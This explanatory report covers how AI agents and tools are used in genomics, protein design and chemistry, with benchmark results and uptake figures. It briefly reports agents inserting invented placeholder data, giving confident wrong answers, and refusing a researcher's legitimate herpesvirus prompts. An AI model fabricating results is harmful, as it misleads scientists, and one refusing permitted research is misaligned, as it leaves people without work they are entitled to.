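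The last step is statistical analysis. If the student compares 400 resistance genes between two wards at the usual 5% threshold, about 20 will appear to differ by chance even if none truly do, so the script has to correct for the number of tests. A model can add this correction, but its input may not show that ten of the samples came from the same drain, which makes them much less informative than samples from ten different drains.

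### From pasted snippets to whole analyses

With a chatbot, the student has to paste in each error message and copy out each fix. An agent such as Claude Code, Codex or Claude Science does this itself. In *BixBench3*, Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) gave agents whole studies to analyse, and each attempt took an average of 695 model turns, more than most people would be willing to paste by hand.

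Claude Science is designed for this kind of work. The user talks to a coordinating agent, which can start other agents to help. It has more than 60 ready-made skills and connectors for fields such as genomics and proteomics. Anthropic says the app records how it made every output so a colleague can reproduce the result.

### Why database access matters

Earlier language models often gave wrong answers when they answered questions about genes from memory. Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*, put 1,600 questions to ten model set-ups and marked 48,000 answers by hand. The questions covered 16 routine tasks, such as finding a gene's official symbol or matching a piece of DNA to its place in the genome. When GPT-4o converted gene identifiers into symbols from memory, 99% of its answers were wrong, but web access raised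 its accuracy to 99%.

Web access made little difference for questions about single-letter variants, probably because many are too rare to appear online. SeqSnap, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers connected to the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), had the best overall results. It located every variant correctly and placed 92% of the human DNA sequences, a task on which most other set-ups scored close to zero or gave no answer.

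The models in this test are now old, so its scores are a poor guide to how current ones perform. Looking facts up should still help newer models, because no model can reliably memorise every variant.

### How well do agents analyse data?

Scores on newer benchmarks range from 37% to 81%, largely because the tasks are so different.

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
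| BixBench | Answer questions that need a short data analysis | 80.5% | GPT-5.5 |
| BioMysteryBench | Recover a hidden fact from real data | 81.1% (November 2026) | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| BixBench3 | Reproduce the results of a published study | 48% (August 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GeneBench-Pro | Choose a method and estimate a quantity from flawed data | 37.1% (September 2026) | GPT-6 Astra |

The BixBench figure comes from LLM Stats' *BixBench*, which lists only that one model. Its successor, BixBench3, is much closer to a real project. The agent receives a study's raw data, its aim and instructions about methods, and has up to 24 hours to produce the same results files as the original researchers. The 20 studies require 138 files in total. For a table of gene activity, the score multiplies three measures, each between 0 and 1:

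score = match of rows × match of columns × agreement of values

A file passes if it scores at least 0.8. A table that scored 0.95 for rows, 0.95 for columns and 0.88 for values would get 0.79 and fail. Koch and colleagues chose this threshold because files that experts judged to have kept their main biological meaning scored 0.80 on average. Some acceptable files must score below that average, so the best model's 48% may slightly understate its performance. But the test makes the work easier because the agent doesn't have to choose the analysis.

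Models did worst on the largest datasets, averaging 0.10 on studies with more than 100 gigabytes of raw data, compared with 0.37 on those with less than 50. Many of the worst attempts stopped early or repeated a failing command. Some contained placeholder data, which is more dangerous because invented numbers can be mistaken for real results.

### BioMysteryBench and its errors

For BioMysteryBench, experts took real datasets, removed some of the accompanying information and asked agents to recover it. An agent might have to identify the gene a laboratory had switched off, or the virus that had infected a patient, with the answer already confirmed by a separate test. This design lets agents use any method. It also allows questions that people can't solve, because the answers don't depend on an expert's analysis.

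Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes 99 questions, each attempted by up to five experts. Of these, 76 were solved by at least one expert. Claude Mythos Preview solved 30% of the other 23, which Anthropic presents as outperforming a panel of experts. That comparison favours the model because the 23 include only questions that no expert solved.

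Success on the hard questions was also less dependable. Each model tried every question five times. Among the questions Claude Opus 4.6 got right at least once, it was correct in at least four of the five attempts on 86% of those that experts could solve and 44% of the hard ones. A researcher who runs an analysis only once therefore can't tell how reliably the model would reach the same answer.

In June 2026, an anonymous biologist criticised the benchmark in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post published by Cremieux. One question asks which human organ a dataset came from, but the genes in it are from mice. Another describes a sample as contaminated with a particular bacterium, although the DNA almost perfectly matches a fungus. A third asks for a norovirus species, but its answer key gives a strain. In a fourth, the same inserted DNA can be described by either of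 two positions, and the question doesn't specify which to report. The biologist also found the sample order in two answer keys suspicious, partly because Codex gave different answers.

The norovirus complaint is easy to check against NCBI's list of species. The two complaints based on Codex are weaker because Codex could be wrong, and the biologist concedes that some of the criticisms may be mistaken. The post is also part of an argument against Anthropic's warnings about biological risk. Anthropic had removed four faulty questions before release, but the biologist was evidently not satisfied with its checks.

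Even if all six criticisms are right, a perfect agent could still score about 94% on the original 99 questions. These errors alone can't explain why the best model scores 81%, but they could easily change the ranking, because Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026) puts the top five models within two percentage points of each other. Its figures imply that it used only 90 questions, since GPT-6 Astra's 56 wrong answers over three runs match its score of 79.26% only if there were 270 attempts. The nine missing questions may include some of the disputed ones.

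Vals AI also found that models overwhelmingly gave confident wrong answers instead of expressing uncertainty. It counts refusals as failures.

### Code that runs and gives the wrong answer

Suppose the student's script finds 500 resistance-gene reads from one ward and 1,000 from another. The second ward seems to have twice as much resistance. But if the machine produced 10 million reads for the first ward and 40 million for the second, the rates are:

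500 / 10 = 50 per million reads

1,000 / 40 = 25 per million reads

The second ward has half the rate of the first, but a script that compares raw counts runs without errors and produces a tidy graph of the wrong result.

*GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) tests for this kind of failure with 129 problems. The problems use simulated data, so Li and Ho know the correct answers and can confirm that plausible mistakes lead to different ones. Each problem contains 3 to 13 decisions where a mistake can make the analysis wrong. Outside reviewers estimated that an expert would need 20 to 40 hours for a typical problem (OpenAI, *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*, 2026).

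One problem concerns an invented inherited disease that affects children only if both parents carry a faulty gene. A person has tested negative, and the agent has to estimate the remaining risk to a child. The correct calculation is:

0.0396 × 0.28 × 0.25 ≈ 0.0028

The first number is the chance that the person is a carrier despite the negative test. The second is the chance that a partner is a carrier, and the third is the chance that a child of two carriers has the disease. Multiplying them is easy, but the first two are hard to get right, and a mistake in either won't produce an error message. The test often misses one kind of deletion in people with this person's ancestry, so an agent that averages the test's accuracy over everyone will get the first number wrong. An agent that counts carriers only among partners who took the test will get the second wrong, because those partners are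 not typical of the full list.

Li and Ho found that agents often detected a problem in the data without adjusting the analysis for it. In one case, GPT-5.5 had to estimate the amount of a protein from measurements of six fragments. It corrected the measurements but averaged all six, including two that gave inconsistent results. GPT-5.6 Sol left those two out. One of the outside reviewers, Lex Flagel of the genomics company Gencove, said that agents "aren't cautious enough about data issues".

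GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of the benchmark's problems in June 2026. OpenAI thought models might master the benchmark by the end of the year, but in September its *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of only 37.1% for the newer model. The same announcement gives GPT-5.6 Sol 32.3%, about five points lower. OpenAI built the benchmark, and its own models lead it, although it used GPT models to make the problems harder, which might be expected to lower their scores.

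### Checks that catch silent errors

The best check is to run the program on a sample with a known answer. The student could sequence a prepared mixture of bacteria, or add 1,000 simulated reads from a resistance gene to a real data file. If the program counts only 600 more reads for that gene, it is missing 40% of them. If it finds many resistance genes in the clean-water control, the cause could be contamination, swapped labels or matching criteria that are too loose.

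Counting the reads left after each step takes almost no effort. If quality control discards 5% of the reads from most samples but 90% from one, the student should find out why before comparing the wards. Plotting the raw data and looking up a few of the reported genes by hand also help.

The student can also repeat the analysis from scratch, preferably with a different program or model that is less likely to make the same mistakes. If the results disagree, something needs to be checked. Someone should also read the code, looking for invented data and for steps that drop samples without a warning.

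Silent errors may become more important as agents improve, because an agent that finishes more analyses has more chances to finish one incorrectly. In BixBench3, badly chosen settings were less common among the lowest-scoring attempts than among attempts overall, probably because many of those never got far enough for the settings to matter.

### Early verdicts on Claude Science

In *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, Mackenzie interviewed three scientists about the tool, and all planned to keep using it. Anthropic had given at least two of them early access, so they may be more enthusiastic than most users.

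Stephen Francis, who studies the genetics of brain tumours at the University of California, San Francisco, used Claude Science to search obscure databases for evidence supporting his team's findings. Its suggested next steps often included his own top three ideas and a couple he hadn't thought of. Some of the suggestions led nowhere, but his team could find that out faster. He also said that accuracy improved noticeably after early users asked for a "replication" button, which makes the system review its own output sceptically. His main complaint was that it refused some of the team's prompts about herpesviruses and brain tumours.

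Jerome Lecoq of the Allen Institute in Seattle mainly used the system for literature reviews. He liked being able to see where each fact came from, but he still found mistakes and thought it needed to get better at judging the quality of papers. Kelvin Lau, a researcher in Lausanne, found it more transparent than ordinary Claude because it showed its code and reasons at each step.

Mackenzie reports no measurements of how much time the tool saved them.

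### Models trained on DNA

Claude and GPT learn mainly from text. A DNA foundation model such as Evo 2 learns from genomes instead. It takes in a sequence of bases and estimates how likely each possible next base is. Researchers can use this to judge a mutation by comparing the probability of the sequence with and without the change:

score = ln(probability with the change) − ln(probability without it)

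If Evo 2 assigns a mutated sequence one-twentieth the likelihood of the original, the mutation's score is about −3. A strongly negative score means that the changed sequence looks unlike those evolution has preserved, which suggests that the mutation may be harmful. Geneticists can use these scores to decide which unstudied variants to examine first. Evo 2 can also generate new DNA sequences, which helps people who design them.

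The score does not show whether the sequencing machine made an error or whether the patient is ill. DNA models are also not the best choice for every genetic question. In a 2025 comparison, specialised models predicted gene expression (how active a gene is) better than general DNA models did. A likely reason is that expression depends on cell type. Liver and brain cells have almost the same DNA but use different genes, and a model trained only on DNA has no information about that difference.

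Researchers can use the two kinds of model together. Anthropic's *Claude Science (beta)* lists Evo 2 among the models the app can connect to, so a researcher could ask for variant scores in plain language. The researcher then has to check both the score and Claude's explanation of it.

### What this work requires

The BixBench3 attempts took 6.8 hours and cost $43 on average, and the longest ran for the full 24 hours. In sessions this long, an agent can lose track of earlier decisions, such as why it excluded a sample. Codex has an experimental feature that should help by letting GPT-6 Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a session.

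Interruptions are a problem for the same reason. OpenAI added extra safety checks to GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking ability, and it warns that they sometimes pause or stop legitimate work. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may have to review an action before the job continues, while in the API the task stops. A student who starts an analysis on Friday evening may find on Monday that it stopped within an hour. Biology filters may also interrupt work on a pathogen's genome.

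The agent also needs access to reference genomes and gene databases, and permission to install software. A hospital that blocks internet access to protect its data would have to keep local copies of the genomes and databases.

Many institutions can't send patients' genomes to an outside company. Claude Science can run on a laboratory's own computer or cluster, so the raw files can stay there. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Claude Science, an AI workspace built specifically for researchers*, only the context that Claude needs goes to the model. But that context could include sensitive data, such as a table of patients' variants that a script prints for Claude to interpret. A hospital therefore has to control what the scripts print as well as where the files are stored.

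## Who uses protein structure prediction and design tools, and for what?

Biologists in many fields look up predicted protein structures, usually for free and within seconds. AlphaFold's database has had more than 3 million users, according to its developers. Far fewer people seem to design new proteins, because design takes several programs, a lot of computing power and a laboratory test at the end. AI agents can now do most of the computing work, which could allow people who have never used the programs to design proteins.

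### What researchers get from AlphaFold

Most researchers don't need to run AlphaFold themselves. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI, a European institute that hosts public biological data, offer more than 260 million predictions in the *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*, free for academic and commercial use. Looking up a structure takes seconds, whereas predicting one can take hours, as Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues (2023) point out in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*.

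Suppose the student surveying hospital wastewater finds a gene that closely resembles a known resistance gene. The student can look up the most similar protein in the database and open its predicted structure. AlphaFold gives each part of the chain a confidence score from 0 to 100. Above 90, the prediction is generally accurate enough to study the site where a drug binds. Between 70 and 90, the overall path of the chain is generally right. Parts that score below 50 often have no fixed shape. If the student's gene differs from the known one at a position that scores 55, the predicted structure is a poor guide to the effect of that difference.

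AlphaFold can also predict both halves of a protein well but give only a low-confidence prediction of how they fit together. The database gives a separate estimate of the error in their relative position, which matters if the antibiotic binds between them.

*AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024) reports that structural biologists, who work out protein shapes by experiment, use the predictions to speed up their work. For example, when they shine X-rays through a protein crystal, the resulting pattern lacks some of the information needed to calculate the shape, so they use a predicted structure as a starting guess. *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database* (Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the common uses, along with predicting the effects of mutations.

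Tsitsa and colleagues also found that 631 of the 20,504 full-length human structures, about 3%, conflicted with the June 2025 version of the sequence database that supplied AlphaFold's inputs. The structure database has since been updated to match that version. A harder problem is that many proteins change shape as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict those changes or how other molecules will bind, as Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (2026).

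The company has dissolved that team, but the database and prediction server remain available. Researchers also have alternatives such as ESMFold2, an AI tool behind a new open-source atlas of predicted proteins (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*).

### What counts as a user?

*AlphaFold*, Google DeepMind's review of the system's first five years (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025), reports 3 million users in more than 190 countries, including over 1 million in low- and middle-income countries. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, reports 4,501,953 users of the database's website. Neither source defines a user. Website counters often recognise browsers or devices, so a biologist who visits from a laptop, an office computer and a phone may be counted three times.

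Frontier Economics' *Open Data* (2026), a study that EMBL-EBI commissioned, shows how much user counts depend on the method. In 2024, 41 million internet addresses connected to the institute's online portal. The study estimated about 520,000 direct users a year, or one for about every 79 addresses, after adjusting for people who use several addresses, people who share one, and other ways of reaching the data. The estimate covers all of the institute's roughly 30 data resources, of which AlphaFold's database is only one.

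DeepMind's total covers more than four years, from July 2021 to November 2025, so it should be larger. But suppose that every user of any EMBL-EBI resource had also used AlphaFold, and that nobody had come back for a second year:

520,000 × 4.3 ≈ 2.2 million

Even this generous assumption gives less than 3 million. Frontier Economics chose its assumptions to give a low estimate, which may explain part of the gap. Counting some people more than once probably explains some of the rest. But both totals leave out people who see AlphaFold's predictions through other databases.

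The 3 million figure is therefore best read as a rough measure of reach. It includes people who opened one structure out of curiosity as well as people who depend on the database every week. Far fewer people seem to run new predictions. AlphaFold Server, a free website for non-commercial research, has made more than 8 million predictions, but Hassabis and colleagues describe its users only as "thousands of researchers".

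These tools can reach researchers in poorer countries because a laboratory without powerful computers can use the same predictions as one that has them, though the extent of that reach is harder to measure. Hassabis and colleagues give the example of two Turkish undergraduates who taught themselves structural biology from online AlphaFold tutorials and then published 15 papers. Most users will not do anything like that, but the example shows that this kind of research can need little equipment.

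### Tracing AlphaFold through citations

Citations show who used AlphaFold in published research. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) traced them in *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, a study for the Innovation Growth Lab, which researches innovation policy. They found nearly 41,000 papers that cite at least one of three core AlphaFold papers, and about 640,000 more that are linked only indirectly, for example by citing one of the 41,000.

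A paper may cite AlphaFold only in its introduction, so Ampudia Vicente and Richardson used data on the purpose of each citation to separate background mentions from actual use. They estimated that about 218,000 papers use elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods.

That number needs care, because most of these papers have only an indirect link. The study classifies 68% of the direct citations and 38% of the indirect ones as methodological:

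0.68 × 41,000 ≈ 28,000

0.38 × 640,000 ≈ 243,000

Together these make about 271,000, close to the 269,900 in the full version of the study. The lower figure of 218,000 comes from a version with a smaller total of 550,000 linked papers, and in both versions the share of linked papers is about 40%. In either version, about 28,000 papers cite AlphaFold directly for their methods. Researchers further down the citation chain may have used a method that depends on AlphaFold without using AlphaFold themselves. The papers that cite it directly involve about 63,000 researchers, roughly one for every 48 of the database's reported users. Some of the other users will be students, company scientists who don't publish, or researchers who used a structure without citing it.

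### More structures, but few extra papers

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson compared researchers who built on AlphaFold with others in structural biology. They also looked at researchers who built on three other groups of highly cited advances: AI methods for protein prediction, non-AI prediction methods, and other work in structural biology. These groups help separate AlphaFold's effect from the general advantage of working with the newest methods.

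They matched researchers on characteristics such as field, location and publication history, then used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose researchers who adopted AlphaFold went from 4 structures a year to 7, while similar non-adopters went from 4 to 5. The estimated effect would be (7 − 4) − (5 − 4), or 2 more structures a year. This method removes lasting differences between the groups and changes that affect everyone, such as the pandemic.

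The largest difference was in experimental structures. Researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted them to the Protein Data Bank, the main public archive, at a rate 45% to 49% higher than the baseline. These structures tended to be less like known ones but often had lower resolution, perhaps because unfamiliar proteins are harder to study. Individual researchers published only 2.5% more papers and laboratories only 5.1% more, similar to the increases for most other advances. One paper can report several structures, and a predicted shape speeds up only one part of a project.

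The results for medicine are mixed. Papers linked to AlphaFold were about twice as likely as the baseline to be cited by a clinical article, but the study found no such increase for the researchers themselves. Only 9.4% of the papers that cite AlphaFold directly concern disease, compared with about 24% of structural biology overall. Hassabis and colleagues say that more than 30% of AlphaFold-related research focuses on understanding disease, so they presumably use a broader definition.

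All of these results are associations. A laboratory that wins a large grant might adopt AlphaFold and buy a better microscope in the same year, and the estimated effect of AlphaFold would then include the effect of the microscope. Causation could also run the other way. A scientist who is about to finish an experimental structure has a good reason to use AlphaFold and cite it, so people with more structures on the way may be more likely to count as adopters. The study acknowledges that it cannot establish cause without an experiment.

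Google DeepMind supported the work, but the Innovation Growth Lab says it kept full control of the methods, analysis and report. It is a good sign that the report includes the small increase in papers, 2.5%. DeepMind's own review omits that figure but cites the increase in structures and the doubled chance of a clinical citation.

A second citation study, *The Impact of Research Data Infrastructures* (Romasanta, Wareham and Pujol Priego, 2025), found that studies using the database were more focused on applications and involved fewer institutions. One possible reason is that a laboratory no longer needs a partner to work out a structure, though this analysis was exploratory.

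### How to design a new protein

Researchers use prediction tools to find the shape of a known sequence, and design tools to find a sequence that will do a chosen job. A common job is binding, in which a new protein attaches tightly to a chosen target. Many medicines work by binding to something in the body, and diagnostic tests use binding to detect a substance. The wastewater student might want a protein that binds to a resistance enzyme, so that a simple test could detect the enzyme in a sample.

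The first step is to choose the target and the part of its surface where the new protein should attach. Choosing that site requires the target's structure, from either an experiment or a prediction. A groove may be easier to bind than a smooth, flexible surface, which gives the new protein little to hold on to.

The second step is to generate a backbone, the path that the new protein's chain will follow. RFdiffusion, a widely known program for this, starts from random positions and gradually turns them into a plausible shape. The user can specify where the protein should touch the target, or require the protein to be symmetrical. Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024) describe the program's inputs and outputs in *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations*, a comment to the US government from scientists associated with Rosetta Commons, a community that develops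 protein design software.

A backbone has no amino acids assigned to it yet, so the third step is to find a sequence that should fold into it. ProteinMPNN proposes sequences for the backbone, with a confidence score for each. Designers usually generate several, because many sequences can fold into nearly the same shape.

Next, the designer gives each sequence to a structure prediction program such as AlphaFold, which does not need the intended backbone. If the predicted shape nearly matches that backbone and is attached to the right place on the target, the design has passed a useful check. Designers discard most candidates at this stage because a prediction costs much less than a laboratory test.

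Finally, a laboratory orders DNA that encodes each remaining sequence, uses it to make the protein, and measures whether the protein binds. The usual measure is the dissociation constant, K, and a lower value means tighter binding. If there is much more binder than target, the share of the target that is occupied at binder concentration c is:

c / (c + K)

At a concentration of 10 nanomolar, a binder with a dissociation constant (K_D) of 10 nanomolar occupies half of the target. One with a K_D of 1,000 nanomolar occupies about 1%, so the student's test would hardly detect it.

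### Who designs proteins?

Protein designers are harder to count than people who look up structures because they don't all use a single website. Many download the code and run it themselves, while others use web servers or hosted notebooks, which run the programs on someone else's computers. Download counts would be a poor estimate of the number of users, since one person may install ProteinMPNN for a whole laboratory and an automated system may download it again for every job.

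The available figures still suggest that far fewer people use design tools than structure prediction tools. Rosetta Commons includes hundreds of developers and scientists from more than 100 academic and private laboratories, but many people use its tools without joining, so its members are only the core of the field. Public collections of tested designs are also small. The two largest contain about 5,700 designs for 40 targets, according to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026). Companies keep many of their designs private, but even in Benchling's sample of companies already using AI, design tools were less common than structure prediction.

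Developers are more interested in design than these figures might suggest. Epoch AI listed 1,196 AI models relevant to biology, most of them released since September 2024, and found that nearly half were for protein engineering or small-molecule design. Universities produced most of the models. The list shows which tools exist, though, not how widely they are used, and a new model may have no users outside the group that built it.

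The people who use structure prediction and the people who design proteins overlap. Designers use structure prediction in nearly every project, so some of the 63,000 researchers who built directly on AlphaFold are designers. Users of structure prediction are much less likely to design proteins, because a cell biologist, for example, can look up hundreds of structures without needing a new protein.

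### Claude runs the design process

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which Claude did the computing steps of protein design with almost no human help. The experiment used two models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, inside Claude Science. Claude chose where on each target a protein should attach, ran publicly available design and prediction programs, improved the results over several rounds and selected about 30 designs per target in each run. People approved requests for things such as network access, fixed technical faults and ordered the finished designs. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins.

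Claude found binders for 14 of the 15 targets with usable results. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound, or about 27%.

| Model and set-up | Time and maximum computing | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all targets in one session | 48 hours; 12,500 processor hours | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, all targets in one session | 48 hours; 12,500 processor hours | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, each target separately | 24 hours and 2,500 processor hours per target | 35.1% |

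Anthropic puts the usual success rate at 10% to 15%, based on a public collection of designs. The comparison with Claude is loose because the collection covers other targets and many designers, some of whom had much less computing power. Claude's own success rate also ranged from 0% to 90% depending on the target, and most of its targets are standard tests that researchers have studied extensively.

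A comparison on a single target is more convincing. For RBX1, a small human protein that helps cells destroy other proteins, 40% of Mythos Preview's 30 designs bound, compared with 3.7% of the 245 entries in an earlier public competition. Claude's top-ranked design also bound more tightly than the competition's winner. The margin of error on the 40% is about 18 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

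The process is still unreliable. None of 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, a bacterial protein with a smooth surface, was confirmed to bind. Mythos Preview also failed on TNFα, a protein that triggers inflammation, although the generally weaker Opus 4.8 succeeded, and Anthropic doesn't know why.

A higher success rate makes design affordable for smaller laboratories. If each design binds with probability p, independently of the others, the number needed for a 95% chance of at least one binder is:

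n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

A laboratory would have to test 24 designs at a rate of 12%, but only seven at 35%. Difficult targets will need more, and for some the same process may never produce a working design.

### Could a beginner do it?

Claude's results suggest that a biologist could obtain a binder without learning to run the design programs. Curtis and colleagues described a very different situation in December 2024, citing a test in which GPT-4 tried to write instructions for designing a protein with Rosetta. The instructions looked reasonable but mostly repeated existing tutorials and contained mistakes.

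Still, the experiment did not test beginners. Anthropic's team chose the targets and wrote a prompt of roughly 30,000 tokens, probably more than 20,000 words of expert instruction. Anthropic has published the prompt, so others can start from it, but they would need computing power and the ability to recognise when the prompt didn't suit their problem. At an illustrative price of $2 per processor hour, the maximum number of hours for one target would cost $5,000, excluding laboratory work.

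Access is another limit, because Anthropic did not make protein design generally available in Claude Fable 5 at the time of the experiment. Specialists can run the same design programs directly, so this restriction mainly affects researchers who need an agent to run them.

A binder also needs much more work before it can become a medicine. Small proteins of this kind are not a standard type of drug, and tight binding does not show that a protein is safe or lasts long enough in the body. But a good binder may be most of what the user needs for a research tool or diagnostic test.

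Agents also need reliable information about existing structures. In October 2026, RCSB PDB introduced a beta service that lets agents search the Protein Data Bank directly (*Announcing a New Beta MCP Server*, 2026). Searching the database is safer than relying on a model's memory, because a mistake about the target would undermine every later step.

### Open code, local computers and viral proteins

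Protein designers want to read and change the code of the tools they use. Curtis and colleagues point out that researchers have made advances by working with the internals of earlier models, which they could not do through a website that only returns results. Scientists also need a model's code and weights (the numbers it learned in training) to check published results. When *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 without its code, some researchers objected that nobody could reproduce the work. Epoch AI found that about 58% of the biology models in its database have open code for running them, but only about 23% have open weights.

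A company with an unpublished drug target may not want to send it to someone else's server, and a laboratory that tests thousands of candidates cannot easily enter them one by one on a website. Both need to run the programs on computers they control. Commercial researchers cannot use AlphaFold Server.

Many users are experienced biologists with little training in computing, so they also need clear instructions. Curtis and colleagues argue that withholding documentation would hinder these users and do little for security.

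People who develop vaccines and antibodies need tools that can handle proteins from dangerous viruses. A vaccine designer may have to stabilise a viral protein so that the immune system learns to recognise it. South Korea and the United Kingdom have approved a COVID-19 vaccine that uses computationally designed proteins. AlphaFold's database left out viral proteins in 2023 but gained a collection for pandemic preparedness in September 2026. New additions include about 12,700 high-confidence predictions of paired viral proteins.

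Some tools limit work on viruses. AlphaFold Server blocks a small number of viral sequences, and the developers of ESM3-open, a protein design model, removed sequences unique to viruses from its training data. A vaccine researcher who uses ESM3-open may have to train it further or choose another model. Only 3.2% of the models in Epoch AI's database have any documented safeguards, and more than half of those are large language models.

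Curtis and colleagues argue that refusals are poorly suited to design tools because a sequence or a set of coordinates does not reveal what the user intends. This is a good reason not to expect a filter to recognise bad intentions, but a weaker argument against all limits, since a developer could still restrict a few very dangerous capabilities and check who asks for them. Curtis and colleagues accept that some access controls may be warranted, provided that small academic groups get help running the controls and other researchers can still build on the models.

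Protein designers disagree widely on whether safety ever justifies restricting a design tool, according to a survey of people at a Rosetta conference and in the wider network. Most respondents doubted the safety reasons developers had given for past restrictions, and some suspected commercial motives. A developer that wants designers to accept a limit on particular targets will probably have to explain the risk and show that the limit reduces it.

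## How do chemists use language models and synthesis planning?

Chemists plan synthetic routes with retrosynthesis software, also called synthesis planners, and use language models mainly to write, code and read papers. AstraZeneca runs a planner on every molecule its chemists design, but few figures exist on everyday use elsewhere. A language model can now operate a planner, although few chemists seem to work that way yet.

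### Retrosynthesis as a search

Paracetamol, the painkiller, makes a simple example of how a planner works backwards. It consists of a ring-shaped part joined to a small acetyl group by a type of bond that chemists form routinely. Splitting the molecule at that bond gives two pieces:

paracetamol ⇒ 4-aminophenol + a source of the acetyl group

The arrow means "can be made from". Suppliers sell both pieces, so the search can stop after one step. If 4-aminophenol were out of stock, the planner would go back another step:

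4-aminophenol ⇒ 4-nitrophenol

Suppliers sell 4-nitrophenol too, so this gives a two-step route. A chemist could work that out without a computer, but most new drugs are much more complicated. If a planner considers 25 reactions for each molecule and works back five steps, there are 25⁵, or almost 10 million, possible sequences, even if only one piece needs splitting at each step.

Tu, Choure and colleagues (2025), in *ASKCOS*, describe how a free planner of that name handles this problem. Many of its suggestions come from templates, which are patterns extracted from published reactions that show which bonds change. A neural network ranks the templates by how well they suit the molecule, and a filter removes implausible suggestions. In one of its search methods, ASKCOS then gives each possible reaction a score and explores the one with the highest:

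score = s × v / n + c × √(ln N / n)

Here s is the neural network's rating of the reaction, and v is the share of the resulting pieces that a supplier sells. N is the number of times the search has visited the molecule, n is the number of times it has tried this reaction, and c sets how much the search favours reactions it has rarely tried.

Suppose the search has visited a molecule ten times and c is 1. One reaction has a rating of 0.6, leads only to pieces that suppliers sell, and has been tried seven times, which gives it a score of 0.66. Another has a rating of 0.3, leads to two pieces of which suppliers sell only one, and has been tried three times, which gives it a score of 0.93. The search tries the second reaction next, although it looks worse. Without the adjustment for the number of tries, the planner could spend all its time on the first promising idea and miss a better route.

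ASKCOS returns up to 200 routes by default, which the chemist can sort by number of steps or cost of starting materials. Separate models suggest reaction conditions and predict what each reaction will produce, which helps the chemist spot steps that would make the wrong molecule. Tu and colleagues say that no program can yet reliably judge how hard the product will be to purify.

The results also depend on the catalogue of starting materials. *RetroTAC* (2026), a study of unusually large drug molecules, found that the proposed routes varied substantially between catalogues and sometimes ended in odd starting materials. Its planner stopped at the first complete route, so it could miss better ones. Chemistry World's *Slow march of the retrosynthesis robots* attributes disappointing suggestions to biased and incomplete data. Chemists seldom publish failed reactions, so planners have few examples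 of them.

### What a language model adds

ChemCrow and Coscientist (not to be confused with Google's Co-Scientist) connected GPT-4 to chemistry software in 2023. Newer systems use the same idea. In *RetroAgent* (2026), a language model gets possible reactions from a specialised model, chooses which to pursue, and checks whether suppliers sell the starting materials.

A chemist can also correct such a system in plain language. In one example from *ReTRACE* (2026), an agent received feedback to use a more readily available starting material and to buy one component instead of making it. With a conventional planner, the chemist would have to change the settings or edit the route by hand. A language model can also search papers for similar reactions and translate between a compound's name and its structure.

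Translation is risky because chemists' software often writes structures as strings of characters. In SMILES, a common notation, paracetamol is CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1. If a model drops the "(O)", the string is still valid but describes acetanilide, an older painkiller that doctors abandoned because it was toxic. RetroAgent avoids copying errors by giving each molecule a short label, such as M1, which the language model uses instead of the full string when it works on the route.

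Language models used alone can also produce invented facts and outdated information, according to *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Chemistry* (2026). Gabe Gomes of Carnegie Mellon University, who led the work on Coscientist, calls it a misconception that using a language model is "like asking an oracle for an answer" (Smith, 2025, *Team Provides a Roadmap for Large Language Models in Chemical Research*).

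Connecting a model to a planner reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. ReTRACE reports an audit of 37 to 40 agents' routes in each of six set-ups. Routes averaged from 0.72 to 1.65 rejected steps, depending on the set-up. If bad steps occurred at random, about 49% of routes in the best set-up and 19% in the worst would have none. One bad step can make a route useless unless a chemist can replace that step. The agents also wasted effort by repeating an identical request to their tools about ten times per target.

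### Tests of chemical knowledge

ChemBench, a 2025 benchmark, contains more than 2,700 expert-written questions. According to OpenAI's January 2026 report on scientific use, leading models beat human chemists on average but struggled with some basic tasks and gave wrong answers with too much confidence. A high average is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right. Chemists usually look up answers they are unsure of, but an overconfident model doesn't warn the user that its answer may be wrong.

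The models in that study are now old. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 Pro, which is also no longer current, scored 93.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With scores that high, such questions can no longer distinguish the best models, so harder tasks are more informative.

One such task is explaining a reaction's mechanism, the sequence in which bonds break and form. A model may have memorized what a reaction produces without being able to work out the steps, which a chemist needs to predict how an unfamiliar molecule will react. OpenAI cites oMeBench, a test of mechanisms in organic chemistry, as evidence that models still need human oversight.

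Tests of whole routes are closer to what drug chemists do. *A Large Language Model for Chemistry and Retrosynthesis Predictions* (2025) tested a specialised model, ECNU-ChemGPT, on 262 routes, containing 1,448 reactions, from the *Journal of Medicinal Chemistry*. Its first suggestion matched the published reaction much less often than on a standard test set. Only 13 predicted routes, about 5%, exactly matched the published ones.

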